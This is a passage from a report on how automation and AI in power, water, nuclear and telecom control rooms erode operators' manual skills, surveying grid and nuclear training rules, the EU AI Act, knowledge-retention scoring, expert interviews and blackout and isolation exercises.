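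A before-and-after study would be stronger, but companies rarely change only one thing at a time. RTE brought a new supervisory system fully into service in October 2024. It also opened the second of three control centres that will replace seven regional ones, and it was adding zone controllers during the same period. Safety-related events involving its control tools rose from about ten a year to 23, mainly because of changes to the software for studying the grid. If interviews before and after 2024 had shown that RTE's operators came to understand the grid less well, any of these changes could have been the reason.

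### Do network staff still understand their networks?

Engineers and trade writers often complain that automation has left network staff unable to understand their own networks. In the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google engineers with long experience of large networks made much the same argument as Bainbridge. Their argument is still informed opinion, because they didn't test staff before and after automation.

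There is better evidence that network engineers can be wrong about their networks. Gember-Jacobson, Wu and colleagues surveyed 51 network operators for *Management Plane Analytics* (2015), asking which management practices cause trouble, and analysed records from more than 850 networks of a large online service. The operators disagreed widely, and some practices they considered fairly harmless had a large effect on how well the networks ran.

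This finding supports only part of the complaint. It shows gaps in knowledge, but not that they have grown or that automation caused them. An engineer who configured every router by hand in 1995 might have had equally mistaken ideas about what made networks fail. Modern networks are also larger and change more often, so a person could know as much as their predecessors and still understand a smaller share of the network.

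The Rogers outage is even weaker evidence that engineers no longer understand their networks. The engineers searched for the cause for 14 hours, but they had lost access to the error logs and the routers. To test the complaint properly, a company could give engineers a realistic fault in a copy of the network, with working logs but no automatic diagnosis, and compare those who had worked with the automation for different lengths of time. Until companies do this, it is reasonable to believe that some network staff have lost practice, but the evidence does not show that they no longer understand their networks.

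### Entering a plan before seeing the machine's

Designers have proposed several ways for operators to keep learning while the software is working, and GridOptions already uses a modest one. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, it gives evidence for and against a range of options instead of giving a single recommendation to accept or reject. They say this draws on operators' expertise and reduces both excessive and insufficient trust. The design is sensible, but the claimed benefit has not been measured and still needs to be tested in the control room.

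The operator can do more of the work by entering a plan before seeing the software's. For example, an operator might propose splitting one substation, and the software would calculate the effect and show three plans of its own for comparison. An operator whose plan would overload a line learns something about the grid. If the operator rejects the software's best plan because a crew is working on one of the switches, the developers learn about a constraint they left out. In a related design, the operator edits the software's plan and has it search again around the changes. In a case study, a prototype of this kind achieved much less switching at slightly higher cost.

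Making a plan first takes time, so a company might not ask for it every day. Twenty minutes once a week would take each operator about 17 hours a year. The operator would practise on the real grid, and the company would get a record of how good unaided plans are. If the plans got worse over two or three years, that would be direct evidence that the skill was fading.

### Learning with the tool

Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose a framework in which people and AI learn from each other. Operators need mental models of the infrastructure, of the AI's strengths and weaknesses as well as their own, and of how their decisions affect colleagues. The AI can explain its advice, let operators explore the effects of other choices, prompt them to contribute ideas, or show them patterns in their own decisions. For example, it might show an operator that they nearly always choose the plan with the fewest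 switching actions, even when another would leave more spare capacity.

The AI learns from the operators' feedback, which could preserve some of what experienced staff know but could also spread their mistakes. If everybody in a control room avoids a switch because of a fault that a crew repaired years ago, software that learns from their choices will avoid it too. An operator who sees this may take it as confirmation that the switch should be avoided. Keeping some plans that people made without seeing the software's advice, and checking them against calculations or tests, would help to stop operators and software from reinforcing each other's mistakes.

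The proposed framework draws on engineering and psychology, but the paper reports no trial in which operators who learned with an AI handled its failure better. It also summarises an earlier proposal by Marot and colleagues for an assistant that alerts operators in advance when it has little confidence in its next action. This would give them time to prepare to take over, provided the assistant can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

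### Widening authority in stages

A company can also give software more authority step by step. It might first run the software on live data without showing anyone the results, then let it advise, then let it act after a veto period, and finally let it act alone within fixed limits.

From 2016, AI recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres, and staff carried them out. In 2018 Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that the software was now making the changes itself, after checking them against safety limits that operators had helped to define. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the cooling then returned to conventional automation. The change was made partly because operators found carrying out the recommendations too much work. Even advice that works well can turn into automatic control in this way, because the manual step seems more tiresome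 as the advice improves.

Moving to the next stage should depend on evidence, and ruling out rare errors takes a long time. If operators check 300 of the software's plans and find no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At one plan a day, this takes ten months. A major software update partly restarts the count, because the earlier plans came from a different version.

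Such checks also measure only the software. Its record improves while operators make fewer decisions themselves, so the evidence for giving it more authority can grow as they become less able to take over. A company could avoid this by also requiring at each stage that a crew has recently done the task with the software off, within the time a real failure would allow. RTE could try this in one zone on a calm day, when going back to limits set in advance would waste very little wind power.

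## What laws, standards and government guidance require

Few rules require companies to test their crews with the software switched off. The most specific government advice is the December 2025 guidance on AI in OT, which CISA wrote with eight other agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails.

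The agencies recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses, and to know what to do if the output is wrong. In the water network, an operator could send someone to look into the reservoir. Companies should also set thresholds at which control passes from the AI to a non-AI system, and every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Contracts with suppliers should state when the operating company can switch off AI features.

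The guidance would also limit active control by AI without a human in the loop (a person who takes part in the decision), partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The agencies think large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

A company could follow all of this advice and still have nobody who can run the plant by hand. If its fallback is conventional automation, its staff may never practise manual control, and the fallback may fail for the same reason as the AI, such as a stuck level sensor. The agencies argue that human oversight keeps people trained for emergencies. That is plausible for operators who make decisions, but operators who mainly approve the software's plans get little practice at making decisions themselves.

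The guidance is voluntary, and it sets no interval for manual practice and no test of whether staff can still run the plant by hand. A press release from NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the nine agencies that issued the guidance, lists six key measures. They include fail-safe mechanisms and a human in the loop for critical decisions, but not maintaining manual skills.

### Presence, knowledge and demonstrated performance

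A rule can require operators to be present, to have certain knowledge, or to demonstrate what they can do. For the reservoir, a regulator could require an operator on duty at all hours, or a certificate that the operator has passed a course on the pumps. It could also require a timed exercise in which the operator has to notice a false level reading and get a pump running by hand.

Presence is the easiest to inspect, because an inspector only needs the shift schedule. A timed exercise takes more effort but can expose several weaknesses at once, such as a technician who takes too long to reach the works, a remote start command that fails, or a starting sequence that nobody remembers.

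Some rules require only a document. In the United States, a 2018 law requires drinking-water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to review their emergency response plans every five years, but a plan can satisfy the law even if nobody on shift can find a valve it lists.

### Grid operators in North America

After the 2003 blackout, the US Congress made reliability standards for the power grid mandatory. One of them requires the people who direct the grid in real time to hold a certificate from NERC, which they get by passing an exam. According to *How to get NERC Certified*, a guide by the training company HSI, they must renew it every three years with at least 30 hours of training on the standards and at least 30 hours of simulation or emergency-response training.

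Thirty hours in three years averages ten a year, but hours measure attendance, and a three-year total allows long gaps. An operator who did all 30 hours at the start of one period and the next 30 at the end of the following period would go nearly six years between the two sets.

A separate standard, NERC's *Operations Personnel Training*, comes closer to requiring operators to show they can do the work. Each company must list the real-time tasks that affect the grid's reliability, train its operators for them, and review both the list and the training every calendar year. It must also verify "at least once" that each operator can perform each assigned task. If the company adds or changes a task, it has six months to verify that its operators can perform it. Companies responsible for the grid's most critical operating limits must also use a simulator or similar technology for emergency training,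 but the standard sets no required hours or frequency.

This standard took effect in British Columbia in October 2016. A company there that checked an operator on a task that month could still comply ten years later without checking again, provided the task had not changed. Unused skills fade fast enough, on average, that such a check is little evidence of an operator's current ability after a year or two. Many companies probably test more often, and the yearly review gives them an occasion to do so, but the standard does not require more frequent tests.

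It also leaves them to decide what counts as a pass. The attached guidance suggests stating how quickly or accurately an operator must perform a task. As evidence, a company can show an auditor a supervisor's check sheet with the employee's name, the date and the completed task.

Automation could shorten the list of tasks. If software starts choosing switching plans, a company might conclude that its operators no longer perform this task and stop training them for it. It could instead list "choosing a switching plan while the software is unavailable" as a separate task, which would bring the fallback under the standard. The second approach is safer, but the company chooses how it draws up the list.

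The standard also leaves out some of the people who matter in a failure. It excludes the field staff who operate switches for transmission owners, although similar crews restored power by hand in Ukraine. Companies must train some support staff in how their work affects the operators' tasks. NERC defines these staff as people who coordinate outages or calculate operating limits, but the definition doesn't cover computer staff like those at FirstEnergy, who restarted a failed server without telling the operators that their alarms had stopped working.

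Dahlgren explains in *PER-006 and You* that companies operating power plant generators have had to train certain staff on protection systems since April 2021. The previous rule only required the companies to be familiar with the purpose and limitations of these systems, and many people in the industry found it too vague to enforce. The new rule is easier to audit, but a training record doesn't show whether the person could recognise a protection device that is disconnecting a plant too early.

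### Licensed operators at US nuclear plants

The US rules for reactor operators are much stricter. Under eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, the government's online text as of August 2026, each licence belongs to one person and covers one facility. To keep it active at a power reactor, the operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to the job.

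These hours ensure that operators are present and have some familiarity with the plant, but they don't guarantee practice in manual control, because a reactor can run steadily for months. The rules therefore also require continuous retraining in cycles of up to 24 months. Operators must pass a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test, in which they show they can carry out a broad sample of their duties.

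The regulations also list 27 exercises, and operators do those that apply to their plant's design. Twelve are due every year, including manual control of the steam generators or their water supply during start-up and shutdown, loss of coolant, and loss of electrical power. The other fifteen are due every two years, including the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction and the failure of a nuclear instrument. Operators can use a simulator for exercises they don't perform in the plant.

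Instead of requiring the list, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve a programme that a company has developed from a systematic analysis of the job, and US power plants generally train this way. Senior operators get credit for directing an exercise while somebody else moves the controls, so their record may show skill in directing others but not in operating the controls. The written examination and the yearly operating test apply whether a company follows the list or an approved programme.

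eCFR's *§ 55.40 Implementation* requires the NRC to judge licence examinations by the manual NUREG-1021, which sets the written paper's pass mark at 80%. If an operator's performance in a later evaluation is clearly poor, the retraining programme must offer accelerated retraining.

These NRC rules come closest, of those considered here, to what the research on skill decay would recommend, because they require repeated practice, include failures of automation, and test the result. A year would still be a long interval for a procedure that operators practise at no other time. Plants typically reduce this problem by bringing each crew back for training every five or six weeks. Practising a fixed list of familiar failures also may not help operators with an unfamiliar one, a weakness that showed up among the airline pilots. No regulator has compared similar plants with and without such rules,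 so their strictness reflects what the NRC considered necessary and is not evidence of how many failures the training prevents.

Part 53, a separate set of regulations for reactors, allows at most 24 months between complete requalification examinations (eCFR). *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NRC proposed a wide revision of its reactor rules that would, among other things, add flexibility in licensing control-room staff. More flexibility could be reasonable for a reactor that shuts down and cools itself without help, because its operators have less to do in an emergency. It would be harder to justify for a plant whose safety case relies on operators acting correctly within minutes.

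### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the main binding law that requires human oversight of AI in infrastructure. Its Annex III classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

Article 14 requires the supplier to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it in a safe state. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide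 turnover, whichever is higher.

These articles cover more of the six conditions for an intervention than the North American grid standards do, and they mention authority explicitly. However, they set no training hours, interval or pass mark. They also concern a person's ability to oversee the AI, not their ability to do its work. An operator at the water company might reliably recognise a bad pumping plan and stop the software, as the Act requires, but be unable to work out a good plan, even though a safe response for a water supply involves more than stopping the software.

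The Act also covers only some of the AI used in critical infrastructure. Its introductory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure, people or property but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, and gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. Software that schedules pumps to save electricity may not qualify, although a broader definition elsewhere in the Act includes components whose failure would endanger health or property. Annex III does not list chemical plants. A controller that only follows rules written by a person, like the one that switches the reservoir's pump, is not AI under the Act, although it can reduce an operator's practice just as much.

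The duties for systems in Annex III were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the supporting technical standards were not ready, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027. Most systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a company that installs an AI controller in early 2027 could run it for years without having to meet Article 14.

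A single oversight requirement also suits OT poorly, because events in OT unfold at different speeds. Pursiainen (2026), of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, argues that AI performs poorly in cascading failures and in crises that fall outside the assumptions of its training. He proposes four modes of oversight, which companies would match to the task's complexity, the level of risk and the severity of the consequences. The Iberian blackout illustrates the need for an approach like this, since the grid collapsed in 84 seconds but took a long time to restore.

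The table compares what the main rules require.

| Rule | Presence | Knowledge | Demonstrated performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT (voluntary) | Human in the loop for critical decisions | Training in AI and in checking its output | None |
| NERC certification | Certified operators in real-time posts | Exam, then 30 hours on standards every three years | None after the exam, only hours of simulation or emergency training |
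| NERC training standard | None | Training for each listed task | Each task at least once |
| US nuclear rules (Part 55) | Five to seven shifts a quarter | Written exam in each cycle of up to two years | Operating test every year |
| EU AI Act | People assigned to oversight | "Necessary competence, training and authority" | None |

The requirements written for AI cover only whether a person is present and has the necessary knowledge, while the two that test operators' performance were written for conventional automation. A grid company or nuclear plant that installs AI must still follow its existing rules, which give its operators some protection against losing their skills. A water company that installs AI may have only its own policy to provide that protection.

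### Regulators' papers and proposals for stronger rules

Energy regulators have so far responded to AI mostly with advice. Ofgem, which regulates energy companies in Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. It covers governance, risk and staff competence, but it adds no binding test of manual operation. NERC's white paper on AI in real-time grid operations is also advisory and doesn't change the training standard.

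Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) that this is too slow. They expect AI to displace workers gradually and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They propose remedies for immediate use because changing course will become harder and more expensive once AI is built into these systems.

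The argument about timing is especially convincing for manual skills. A company that tests its crews now, while some members still remember working without the software, can compare later crews with them. If it waits until the experienced staff have retired, it won't know how much skill it has lost and may have nobody left to teach the remaining staff.

In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Price (2026) warns that if employers or governments assume permanent automation is close, they may let training and career paths collapse and end up without enough workers for essential jobs. The reserve he calls for would help a company in the position of Norsk Hydro, which needed many more workers than usual for weeks. But reservists also lose skills they don't use, so the reserve would give a company little protection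 unless its members practised regularly.

Regulators could also set requirements for the service and let companies decide how to meet them. *Cyber physical resilience*, which presents a 2024 report by advisers to the US president, calls for utilities to guarantee a minimum level of service even when they lose digital functions, for example through backup systems or fully manual operation. A regulator might require the water company to supply half the usual amount for three days without its supervisory system. The company could then buy a second, independent controller or train more technicians, whichever worked better.

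Such a target needs a test, or the company will only promise to meet it. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for testing human fallback deliberately before AI runs real plants and hospitals. The post is an opinion, not a worked-out standard. A full test can also be dangerous. A water company could run one pumping station by hand for a day with the automation ready to resume, but no regulator would black out a city to test how well the grid company restores power. Companies will have to use simulators and partial exercises to test human fallback for the largest failures.

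### Does a required human only absorb the blame?

Critics of human oversight see a danger in requiring it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. She argued that the operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. The accident at Three Mile Island was one of her examples.

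The legal scholar Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms used by governments and found that people were largely unable to do what the policies expected of them. He argued that such policies can therefore do harm, by making flawed algorithms look safe and shifting responsibility from the people who chose them to the people who operate them. His evidence comes from government decisions about people, not from control rooms, but NERC placed a similar expectation on FirstEnergy's operators when it partly blamed them for not noticing that their alarms were silent.

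The objection is strongest against rules that require only that a person be present. If a law had required a person to approve every reactor connection during the collapse of the Spanish grid, that person would have failed, and investigators could have blamed them in the report. On Sterz and colleagues' account of oversight, such a person wouldn't be morally responsible.

A rule that requires demonstrated performance is less open to the objection, because it produces evidence before an accident. Suppose an exercise shows that the water company's technician can't start the pump before the reservoir is empty. The company then has to station somebody closer, raise the alarm earlier or install a better automatic safeguard. If it does nothing and the town runs out of water, its records will show that the technician couldn't have started the pump in time. Green also wanted to shift the burden of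 proof to institutions by requiring them to show that proposed oversight works before they rely on it.

Removing the requirement would not settle who is responsible either. People would still have to restart the grid after a collapse or close a valve that the automation can't move, and without required training and tests they would be less prepared to do so. The company could also blame them for mistakes in that work.

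However, after an accident, a company could argue that the failure must be personal because the operator had passed a test, even if the test covered a different fault. This risk depends largely on who is responsible for operators' competence. NERC's training standard places that duty on the company, which must verify its operators' abilities, and so does Article 26 of the AI Act. The nuclear rules place part of it on the individual, who must pass to keep the licence. Individual licences give operators a strong reason to prepare and some standing to refuse unsafe orders, but they also make it easier to treat an accident as one person's failure.

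A rule could require a company to state which failures its operators have practised and how long each response takes. For a failure that leaves less time than that, the company would have to provide automatic protection rather than rely on an operator.

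## Organisational records, surveys and exercises: how knowledge is lost and kept

Before a company can state which failures its operators can handle, it has to find out what its staff know and what it would lose if particular people left. Companies, especially nuclear ones, have kept records of this for more than twenty years. Few of these records compare a company that tried a remedy with a similar one that did not, so they are better evidence of how companies lose knowledge than of which remedies work.

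### Where the knowledge sits

The water company keeps its institutional knowledge in at least five places and can lose it differently in each.

| Place | Example | How the company loses it |
|---|---|---|
| People | An engineer remembers why the old main burst | She retires, changes jobs, or moves to a contractor |
| Procedures | The steps for starting a pump by hand | A crew replaces a valve and nobody changes the steps |
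| Engineering models | A hydraulic model of the mains | The consultant keeps the files, or the town grows and nobody updates the model |
| Settings and their reasons | The controller never runs both pumps at once | The setting stays in the code, but nobody wrote down the reason |
| Logs | Ten years of levels and flows | A new system can't read the old files |

Allen Maharaj, a network designer at the telecom company Rogers, draws a related distinction between technical and operational knowledge in Broadband Library's *The Human Layer of Artificial Intelligence*. Technical knowledge covers how engineers designed a network to work, and is mostly documented. Operational knowledge covers how the network behaves in bad weather, with ageing cables and equipment from several vendors. Experienced staff learn which patterns in the readings precede a fault, and mostly pass this on in conversation.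 The article is opinion and contains no data, but the burst main fits the distinction well, because a drawing of the works would show two pumps but no reason to avoid running them together.

Undocumented changes are hard to notice because the documents still look complete. If each procedure has a 5% chance per year of being affected by a change that crews don't record, about 40% of the company's procedures will contain an error after ten years. An operator will find such an error by walking through the procedure at the pump, but probably not by only reading it in the control room.

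Outsourcing moves knowledge to another company, often without anyone deciding that it should. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, has published guidance on this risk for companies that run nuclear plants. The South African power company Eskom has a separate section on it in its *Nuclear Engineering Knowledge Management Standard* (2024). Grid companies have the problem too. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced a lesson from an incident about a loss of telecommunications due to a lack of contractor oversight.

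A support contract may be least useful during a widespread attack, when many customers need the supplier's engineers at once. If ten water companies depend on a supplier with four engineers who can rebuild a controller, an attack on all ten will leave most of them waiting for help.

### How many people are leaving

In the late 1990s, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government power company, foresaw a wave of retirements at its nuclear plants. According to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006), the average age of its staff was approaching 47, and people retired at 55 on average. About 35% of the workforce then retired over six years, and TVA expected another 35% to become eligible within the next five.

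More recently, the International Energy Agency surveyed about 700 energy companies, unions and training institutions for its *World Energy Employment 2025*, and more than half reported critical hiring bottlenecks. The agency also calculated that in advanced economies, 2.4 energy workers were nearing retirement for every new worker under 25. That ratio somewhat exaggerates the gap because companies also hire people over 25. Organisations with hiring problems may also have been keener to answer the survey, which would inflate the share reporting bottlenecks.

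In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office reported a government projection that water utilities would have to replace about 8% of their operators each year until 2026, about the same rate as for US workers in general. Water utilities may therefore not lose people unusually fast, but replacing what those people know could still take unusually long.

None of these figures measures knowledge. A company could lose five operators who all knew the same things and hardly notice, but losing one engineer whose knowledge nobody else had could lead to a burst water main.

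### Scoring the risk for each person

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) introduced a method in 2002 for finding the people whose departure would do the most harm. *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations* (IAEA, 2017) recommends the method to nuclear companies generally. Managers give each employee two scores from 1 to 5 and multiply them.

| Score | When the person will probably leave | How hard the knowledge is to replace |
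|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Critical, unique and undocumented; 3–5 years of training and experience; no replacement ready |
| 4 | The third calendar year | Critical, but with some documents or similar knowledge at other sites; 2–4 years |
| 3 | The fourth calendar year | Important, but documented or known to others on site; 1–2 years |
| 2 | The fifth calendar year | Covered by current procedures and training; less than a year |
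| 1 | The sixth calendar year or later | Common; recruits need little training |

If the total is 20 or 25, managers should act immediately, including by making a plan to retain the knowledge. If it is 16, they should make a staffing plan that covers recruitment, training and the timing of a replacement. If it is between 10 and 15, they should look ahead to how they will fill the position, and if it is below 10, they need only decide whether to replace the person.

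Suppose the water company had applied this method to the control engineer who limited the pumps. It is December 2026 and she plans to retire in the middle of 2028, the third calendar year counting 2026, so she scores 4 for timing. Only she knows the reasons for about thirty controller settings, and she has not written those reasons down, so she scores 5 for difficulty. Her total is 4 × 5 = 20, so the company must act now.

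Her retention plan has to list the critical knowledge, the actions for retaining it, and who is responsible for each action and by when. By March, a colleague could interview her about the settings. By June, she could write the reason for each limit next to it in the code. Her successor could then make the next changes to the controllers while she watches, and explain the limits to the operators.

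The result depends on judgement. Her manager might argue that the code counts as documentation and give her a 4 for difficulty. The total would drop to 16, and the company might hire a replacement without asking about the burst main. The IAEA warns of the opposite error, where managers rate strong performers as having unique knowledge simply because they are good at their jobs. It recommends that the management team review the scores together.

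Multiplying the scores can also delay action for too long. Someone with unique knowledge who will leave in the fourth calendar year scores 3 for leaving date and 5 for difficulty. The product is 15, so the company only has to look ahead, even though a successor may need three to five years to learn the job. By the time the product reaches 20, less than three years remain. The IAEA partly corrects this by advising companies to write a plan for anyone who scores 5 for difficulty, whatever the leaving date, because people also resign or get promoted.

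Scoring staff can't identify knowledge that nobody has, so the IAEA recommends that managers also list the skills each department needs and count the people who have them. In its example, a simulator unit needs three people with instrumentation and control skills and has none.

The method also assumes that people keep their knowledge as long as they keep their jobs, which is a weak assumption in an automated plant. An operator aged 40 who last started a pump by hand in 2021 scores 1 for timing, so his total can't exceed 5. A company could correct for this by also recording when each person last did the task without the software.

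TVA has used the method at all three of its nuclear plants and its head office. Other power companies and the US nuclear regulator have studied it, and Eskom's standard uses the same two factors. This shows that companies find the method practical. The IAEA says the method has proved useful but concedes that "implementation is often a weak point". The indicators the IAEA suggests include the number of interviews, reports and visits to a knowledge database, and its example of success is carrying out more than 80% of the retention plans. A company could reach that target without checking whether a successor can do the job.

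### Interviewing experts about past incidents

If asked how she runs the network, a control engineer will probably describe the official procedure, but people with long experience often act on cues they have never put into words. The IAEA recommends that trained interviewers draw out this knowledge, which includes the ability to recognise patterns and solve unusual problems.

The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues published an interview technique called the critical decision method in 1989, having developed it partly with experienced firefighters. The interviewer asks the expert to choose a difficult incident in which their experience made a difference, and to tell the story once without interruption. Together they put the events on a timeline and mark the moments when the expert made a decision or changed their understanding of the situation. For each moment, the interviewer asks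 what the expert saw, what they expected to happen next and what else they considered. Finally, the interviewer asks what a beginner would have done, or what the expert would have done if one reading had been different.

The engineer might choose the night the old main burst. At first she says only that the pressure "looked wrong". When the interviewer goes back to that moment, she recalls that the pressure jumped after the second pump started but the flow barely rose, so she concluded that the main below the works could not carry more water. The interviewer asks whether the limit would still make sense if the company had replaced that main, and she says it wouldn't. The company now knows why the limit exists and when it could safely remove it, neither of which is in the code.

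The method has some support from other fields. In a 1993 study, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used it to interview experienced nurses who cared for premature babies. The nurses described early signs of infection, some of which were not in the medical literature of the time. This does not show that a newcomer who reads the interviews can recognise the signs in practice.

Experts can also be wrong. The engineers at the Australian sugar mill wrongly believed for years that a flap controlled the torque on the rollers, and even a skilled interviewer would have recorded that belief. A company should check important claims against logs, a model or a test before it teaches them. Experts may also forget, since an engineer who retires in 2028 may have to recall a burst from 2009. Short interviews soon after each incident would avoid much of this problem. The IAEA lists such briefings among its methods,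 but it doesn't compare their results with those of retirement interviews.

### Running the grid without its software

A company needs exercises to find out what its people can do, because interviews only preserve what they can describe. The US federal energy regulator (FERC, 2017) studied how eight grid companies would restart the grid after a blackout if they had also lost SCADA and the software that analyses the state of the grid. The study team chose companies it considered competent, all of which volunteered, and it learned mostly from documents and discussions.

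All eight companies expected to manage, though more slowly. They would send crews to substations to operate switches and read voltages, drawing some of them from line maintenance and construction. Power plant staff would report the frequency. In the control room, some companies would have "pinners" put coloured pins in paper diagrams to show which lines are live, and scribes keep the log so that operators can concentrate. Engineers could enter the crews' readings in a separate computer model, but one suggested version would receive new data every several hours instead of every several minutes.

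Much of the planning concerned ordinary needs. Some substations have one or two beds, but most have too little food and water and no adequate toilet for a long stay. Crews would usually work 12-hour shifts, and at most 16 hours in an emergency. One company had arranged for helicopters in case the roads were blocked.

Most of the eight companies had trained operators to handle the loss of SCADA in normal running but had never included it in a restoration exercise, so their confidence that they could restart the grid without SCADA rested on untested plans. A few had run such an exercise by 2016 and found gaps that a discussion could easily have missed. Field crews needed security escorts, and people who did not normally read substation meters needed periodic refreshers. Staff also found ways to improve the forms for meter readings when they practised filling them in.

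The ability to sustain manual operation declines as an outage goes on, according to NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), guidance from an association of North American grid companies. Suppose a company needs one person at each of six sites around the clock, which comes to 1,008 hours a week. Twelve people can cover this by each working a 12-hour shift every day, but perhaps only for a week or two. If each person works 42 hours a week, the company needs 24 people, plus cover for illness and holidays.

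### Switching off the real supply

US military bases go further and cut their own power. Congress requires them to test whether they can operate for eight hours without it. In one such exercise, Fort Stewart in Georgia cut its power at 8:30 a.m. on 8 April 2026, and generators were running across the base within a minute, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start* (2026). The tests affect headquarters, hospitals, data centres and family housing, according to the U.S. Army's *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness*.

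A successful exercise on a quiet day is weaker evidence of readiness than one at peak demand. E&E News' *DoD’s new climate drill* describes a series of exercises in which officials keep the date secret and choose periods of peak demand, with outages of up to 12 hours. By contrast, DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that little training was under way at Fort McCoy during its exercise, which probably made the exercise easier.

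Robert McMahon, then the Pentagon official responsible for military bases, told Congress that perhaps the most important lesson of the exercises was the difference between what senior leaders expected and what happened. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he put the cost at $250,000 to $500,000 per exercise. The lesson he drew is one official's impression after four exercises. The exercises test backup power and communications more than manual control, so they are only indirect evidence about control rooms.

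An exercise run by the US defence research agency DARPA came closer to simulating a control-room failure. According to ExecutiveGov, the scenario assumed that a cyberattack had shut down two utility stations for weeks, and teams of grid operators and researchers tried to restore power while other specialists played the attackers. The exercise was meant to test new security tools, not to measure how well operators worked without their usual tools.

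Discussions and simulations cost less and endanger nobody. The American Public Power Association reports that GridEx VIII, the North American grid exercise held in November 2025, combined play by many separate participants with a tabletop discussion for executives. Such exercises can reveal unclear responsibilities between companies, but not physical faults such as a valve that has rusted shut.

Switching off real equipment during an exercise can cause the harm the exercise is meant to prevent. A hospital's generator may fail to start, or a tired crew may close the wrong switch. The worst case on record is the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which happened during a test of how the plant would cope with a loss of electrical power.

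A company can limit the danger by testing one part at a time and deciding in advance when to stop. The water company could start with a full reservoir and put one pumping station under manual control. If nobody got a pump running, the level would take six hours to fall to 50%. An observer with a separate measurement of the level could end the exercise then, with six hours of water left.

### Rehearsing isolation: CI Fortify

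Since 2025, governments have asked infrastructure companies to prepare for much longer disruptions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) says companies should be able to cut their vital OT off from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild that OT completely. The directorate, the Australian government's cybersecurity agency, warns that staff will most likely have to do by hand any automated work that crosses between the isolated OT and other networks, and that staffing levels may make complete isolation difficult.

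CISA published an American version in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it tells companies to assume that in a conflict, their telephone, internet and vendor connections will be unreliable and attackers will have some access to their OT. It also tells companies to plan to run in isolation "for weeks to months", document how their systems work, and practise replacing them.

More detailed advice followed in July 2026, when agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States joined the Australians, as Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* announced. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) explains the steps. A company first identifies its vital systems and the customers who most depend on them, then sets a target such as a number of gallons a day. It maps every connection to those systems and builds points where staff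 can cut them. In the example of an imaginary power company, staff cut the connections in five stages:

1. remote workers' access to the OT
2. remote access from the company's own premises
3. all other connections between the OT and the office networks
4. less important connections to other OT networks
5. everything else that connects the vital systems to the outside

The advice is for companies to test all vital systems together, because testing only some may miss a dependency. For example, a controller might get the time from an office server, or operators might need that server to log in. Before its 2022 outage, a test like this might have shown Rogers that its engineers' only access to the core network depended on that network working. Companies should also keep the plan on paper. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* passes on much the same advice to water utilities.

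Isolation also has risks. Isolated systems miss security updates, specialists outside the company see less of what is happening, and staff who transfer data on memory sticks may also transfer malicious software.

A company can also rehearse isolation without practising manual control. If the water company cuts its outside connections, it loses the forecasts of demand and electricity prices, so somebody has to plan the pumping. But the local controller will still start and stop the pump, so nobody has to do that by hand. To practise both, the company could switch one station to manual control for a day during the isolation test.

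The programme is advisory, and companies have to find the staff and money for it themselves. Government help is also shrinking in the United States. Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*, quotes an industry representative who blames the decision on severe budget cuts. The loss is likely to affect small utilities most, because they are least able to pay for such assessments.

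### AI assistants built on experts' knowledge

Companies have tried to store experts' knowledge in software since at least the 1980s. When the Campbell Soup Company was about to lose a specialist who diagnosed faults in its large soup sterilisers, engineers interviewed him over several months and turned his reasoning into a program that less experienced staff could consult. A modern AI assistant can draw on far more material, including interviews, incident reports and repair notes.

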